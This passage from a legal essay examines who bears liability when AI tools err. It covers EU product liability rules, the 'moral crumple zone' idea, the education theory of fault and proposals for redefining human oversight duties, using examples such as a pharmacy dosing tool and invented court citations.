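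These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety rules already cover, the National Law Review reported that month. Even then, they will not apply to most of the disputes described so far. The list includes tools that help judges research the law, but not general coding agents, search summaries or tools for lawyers. Cars and aircraft have their own safety rules.

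The Act also gives an injured person no claim for damages. The Munich court noted that, under the Act, a person can only complain to a regulator, alongside whatever remedies other laws provide. A breach of the Act could still help an injured person in a lawsuit, because EU product liability law makes a defect easier to prove when a provider has broken a safety rule.

### The Product Liability Directive

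The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software. An injured person does not have to show that the provider was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

To decide this, a court considers how the provider presented the product, including its labels and instructions, and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. According to the directive's preamble, foreseeable use can include a user's lack of concentration, and a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe. If the product is meant to prevent harm, the court also considers whether it failed to do so.

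These rules would help the patient in the pharmacy case. The green tick is part of the tool's presentation, and a busy pharmacist could foreseeably take it to mean the weight had been checked. A grey line reading "weight not verified" would be relevant but would not automatically protect the provider.

The patient must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, though the directive makes each easier to prove. A court can order the provider to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the provider refuses or has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The provider can rebut these presumptions.

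The directive also changes who bears the operator's share. In the earlier example, the pharmacist was 50 percent at fault, the provider 40 percent and the patient 10 percent, so the provider owed $80,000 of the $200,000 in damages. Under the directive, the pharmacist's mistake would not reduce what the provider owes the patient, though the patient's mistake still could. The patient could therefore claim $180,000 from the provider, which could try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. Under the judgment in *Benavides*, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensatory damages.

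The directive covers injuries to people, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not damage to a company's reputation or the loss of business data. It would not have helped the Munich publishers or a company like PocketOS. National law still governs claims against a careless operator.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly protect a machine's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure the operator had little power to prevent.

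One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct display of a critical water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the pumps that would have cooled the reactor. News reports nevertheless blamed "human error".

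Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots held the nose too high until the aircraft fell. Elish points out that under certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot can't cope in that time, only the pilot has failed under the rules. This seems the strongest part of her argument, because it shows how a rule can decide who is at fault before an accident happens.

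Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error that its technicians had no way of seeing. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish expects misplaced blame to be more likely just after a highly publicised accident. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving.

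Elish's concept describes this pattern well, but a court can't decide a lawsuit with it alone. Calling blame misplaced requires knowing how much control the operator had, which the parties usually dispute. Elish writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability, so this is more a limit on how others can use the idea than a flaw in it. The Uber driver had a hard monitoring task but could still have looked at the road. The concept fits Schwartz badly, because he had weeks to look up a handful of cases and nothing about ChatGPT stopped him.

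### Errors that nobody could foresee

Selbst gives four reasons why negligence law fits badly with people's use of AI:

- AI makes errors that its users cannot predict.
- People have limited attention and ability when they work with machines.
- AI brings new security weaknesses into decisions that did not previously involve software.
- Its errors may fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others.

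Courts normally adapt to a new technology as people learn to use it carefully. Selbst doubts that courts will adapt to AI this way, because companies keep their systems secret, the systems change quickly, and the right way to use them depends on the setting. Legislators may therefore need to require AI systems to be transparent and interpretable.

The invented citations are partial evidence against this. In 2023, Schwartz could argue with some plausibility that he had never imagined a chatbot inventing a case, but two years later courts expected every lawyer to know that chatbots could do so. An error can be easy to guard against even when its details are unpredictable. Nobody could have predicted that ChatGPT would invent *Varghese*, but a lawyer could foresee that it might invent something, and looking up each citation catches nearly all such inventions.

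Selbst's worry is more serious when no such check exists. Suppose a tool finds tumours in patterns that radiologists cannot see, and misses one in 200. A radiologist who knows this rate still can't tell which scan the tool has misread. A court could then examine the hospital's decision to use the tool, for example by asking whether it missed fewer tumours than radiologists did without it. But if the tool was the better choice, the patient whose tumour it missed may have no negligence claim against anyone. The security and bias problems make this worse, since an individual doctor is unlikely to notice that an attacker has altered a tool or that it is less accurate for one group of patients.

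### Fault as a failure to educate

Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, accept that companies can't fully predict what a complex system will do. But companies can control how much they test it and what they tell other people about its limits. Smart and colleagues therefore propose to look for fault there. They describe a chain from the developer, who makes the underlying technology, through the procurer, who builds a system for a particular job, to the user. Four things can go wrong along it:

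- **Syntactic failure:** The system misidentifies something, such as a white ball under a red light, and the developer did not explain that this could happen.
- **Semantic failure:** The software does not do what the person who ordered it meant.
- **Testing failure:** Nobody tested an expected situation, or someone tested it badly.
- **Warning failure:** Nobody clearly told the user about a danger that the user could have avoided.

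Suppose a bakery is building a packing machine and asks an outside developer for software that will "check the allergen labels". The bakery means that each label should match the cake, but the developer writes software that checks only whether each box has a readable label. A packer then puts walnut cakes into boxes labelled for plain sponge. The machine doesn't stop the line, and a customer with a nut allergy becomes seriously ill.

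Under ordinary negligence, the argument would probably start with the packer, who had the walnut cakes in front of her. Smart and colleagues would start with what each party had told the others:

| What people knew | Who is mainly at fault |
|---|---|
| The developer told nobody what the software checked | The developer |
| The developer told the bakery, but the bakery did not tell the packer | The bakery |
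| The packer knew that she had to compare cakes with labels, and had time to do it | The packer |
| The packer knew, but the line sent her 60 boxes a minute | The bakery |

In the first row, the bakery may share the fault because its request was vague. Both companies also failed to test for the problem. Either could have put one walnut cake in a sponge box and seen that the line did not stop. The fourth row matters because a warning shifts fault to the user only if the user can follow it. If a clear warning can't keep people safe, Smart and colleagues want companies to redesign the system or not release it.

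This approach suits scope gaps better than the other theories do, because it faults someone for failing to prevent the misunderstanding itself. It also leaves evidence such as emails, manuals and test records, which a court can read more easily than it can reconstruct what an operator was thinking. But it could reward companies for producing more paperwork. Smart and colleagues try to prevent this by preferring specific warnings to broad disclaimers, and they endorse a suggestion that carmakers communicate a system's limits while it is operating, not only in the manual.

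But knowing more does not always make people more careful. In the experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who learned more about a writing assistant accepted more of its mistakes. A company could educate its users honestly and they might still check poorly. The theory is also less useful for people outside the chain, like the Munich publishers, who gain nothing from a warning that searchers ignore. Smart and colleagues call their theory a provocation that needs more work, including on what counts as a failure to educate. They also think strict liability, which does not depend on fault, may be better in some settings.

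### A duty that nobody can perform

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest, Htin argues that laws on human oversight require someone to supervise a system without making sure that anyone can. If the task is beyond human attention or eyesight, Htin writes, merely operating the system becomes a breach of duty, and the operator becomes a "liability sponge".

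Htin uses the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, under which a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. If a doctor must verify a tool that detects patterns invisible to people, no amount of effort would be enough, so the burden is effectively infinite.

But if B is infinite, it can't be less than P × L, so under this calculation the doctor is not negligent. Htin acknowledges that some people draw this conclusion. An impossible duty makes breach inevitable only if a law demands successful oversight regardless of effort, or if a court reasons backwards from the accident and assumes that someone must have been careless. Hindsight is a real risk because it affects all negligence cases and is harder to correct when nobody can explain why the AI failed. The AI Act fits the argument less well than Htin suggests,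 because it places duties on providers and deployers, not personally on the employee who watches the screen.

People can perform many kinds of oversight, so "nobody can perform" is also too strong. They monitor reliable systems poorly, but a lawyer can look up a citation and a pharmacist can ask what a patient weighs. The argument is most convincing for long periods of passive monitoring and for tools that detect what people can't.

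Htin proposes three duties to replace the vague one:

- Deployers would have to design the work so that people can supervise it. A court might require judges to write down their reasoning before they see a computer's risk score, and employers would train operators on how the system fails.
- Developers would have to show that their systems are robust. If a system caused an unexplained harm, a court would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised standard.
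- Deployers and developers would both have to monitor systems in use and report serious failures, so that others could learn how likely those failures are.

Htin supports the second duty with the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose 200 hospitals each process 10,000 forms a year, and rechecking a form costs $1. The hospitals would spend $2 million a year on rechecking. If adding a choice between pounds and kilograms cost the pharmacy tool's developers $20,000, they could mostly remove the problem for 1 percent of what the hospitals would spend in a year.

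The proposed defence is less convincing, because a developer could follow every step of a risk-management standard and still display a tick that pharmacists misunderstand. Compliance should count as evidence of care, but a court would also need to know whether anyone had tested how users understood the tick.

### The case for holding operators responsible

All four theories move some attention away from the operator, but there are good reasons not to move too much. The operator is often the last person who can stop an error and the only one who can see the particular case. A provider can improve a tool's average result, but the tool's developers will never meet the patient. A pharmacist can phone the ward, and someone looking at a frail patient can question whether a weight of 154 kilograms is plausible.

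Excusing operators could also discourage checking. Selbst worries that professionals could escape their duties this way, and Schneier has the same worry about companies. If a business had to answer for its employees' mistakes but could blame its AI for the same ones, it would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors even when the AI was worse.

How well liability encourages checking depends partly on the penalty. Looking up nine citations might take a lawyer 45 minutes, which costs $225 at $300 an hour. If one unchecked brief in 50 led to a $5,000 fine, the expected fine would be only $100. A lawyer who considered only money would skip the check, which supports the Alabama judge's view that courts need stronger penalties. Most lawyers also care about their reputation and their clients, so the real incentive is larger than $100. But the experiments on accountability suggest that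 expecting to answer for mistakes does not always make people check more carefully.

Liability can also discourage useful products. Schneier cites tests in which AI Overviews were wrong about 10 percent of the time, and estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 faulty summaries every second. That estimate is probably too high because it assumes that every search produces an overview, and Schneier expects most of the errors to be harmless. Even so, Google could not have a person check each summary. But it could automatically compare summaries with their sources, or show no overview when someone searches for a company's name and the word "scam".

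An injured patient can have a claim against both the provider and the operator, who can argue afterwards about their shares of the liability. This gives the pharmacist some reason to check the weight and the developers some reason to fix the form.
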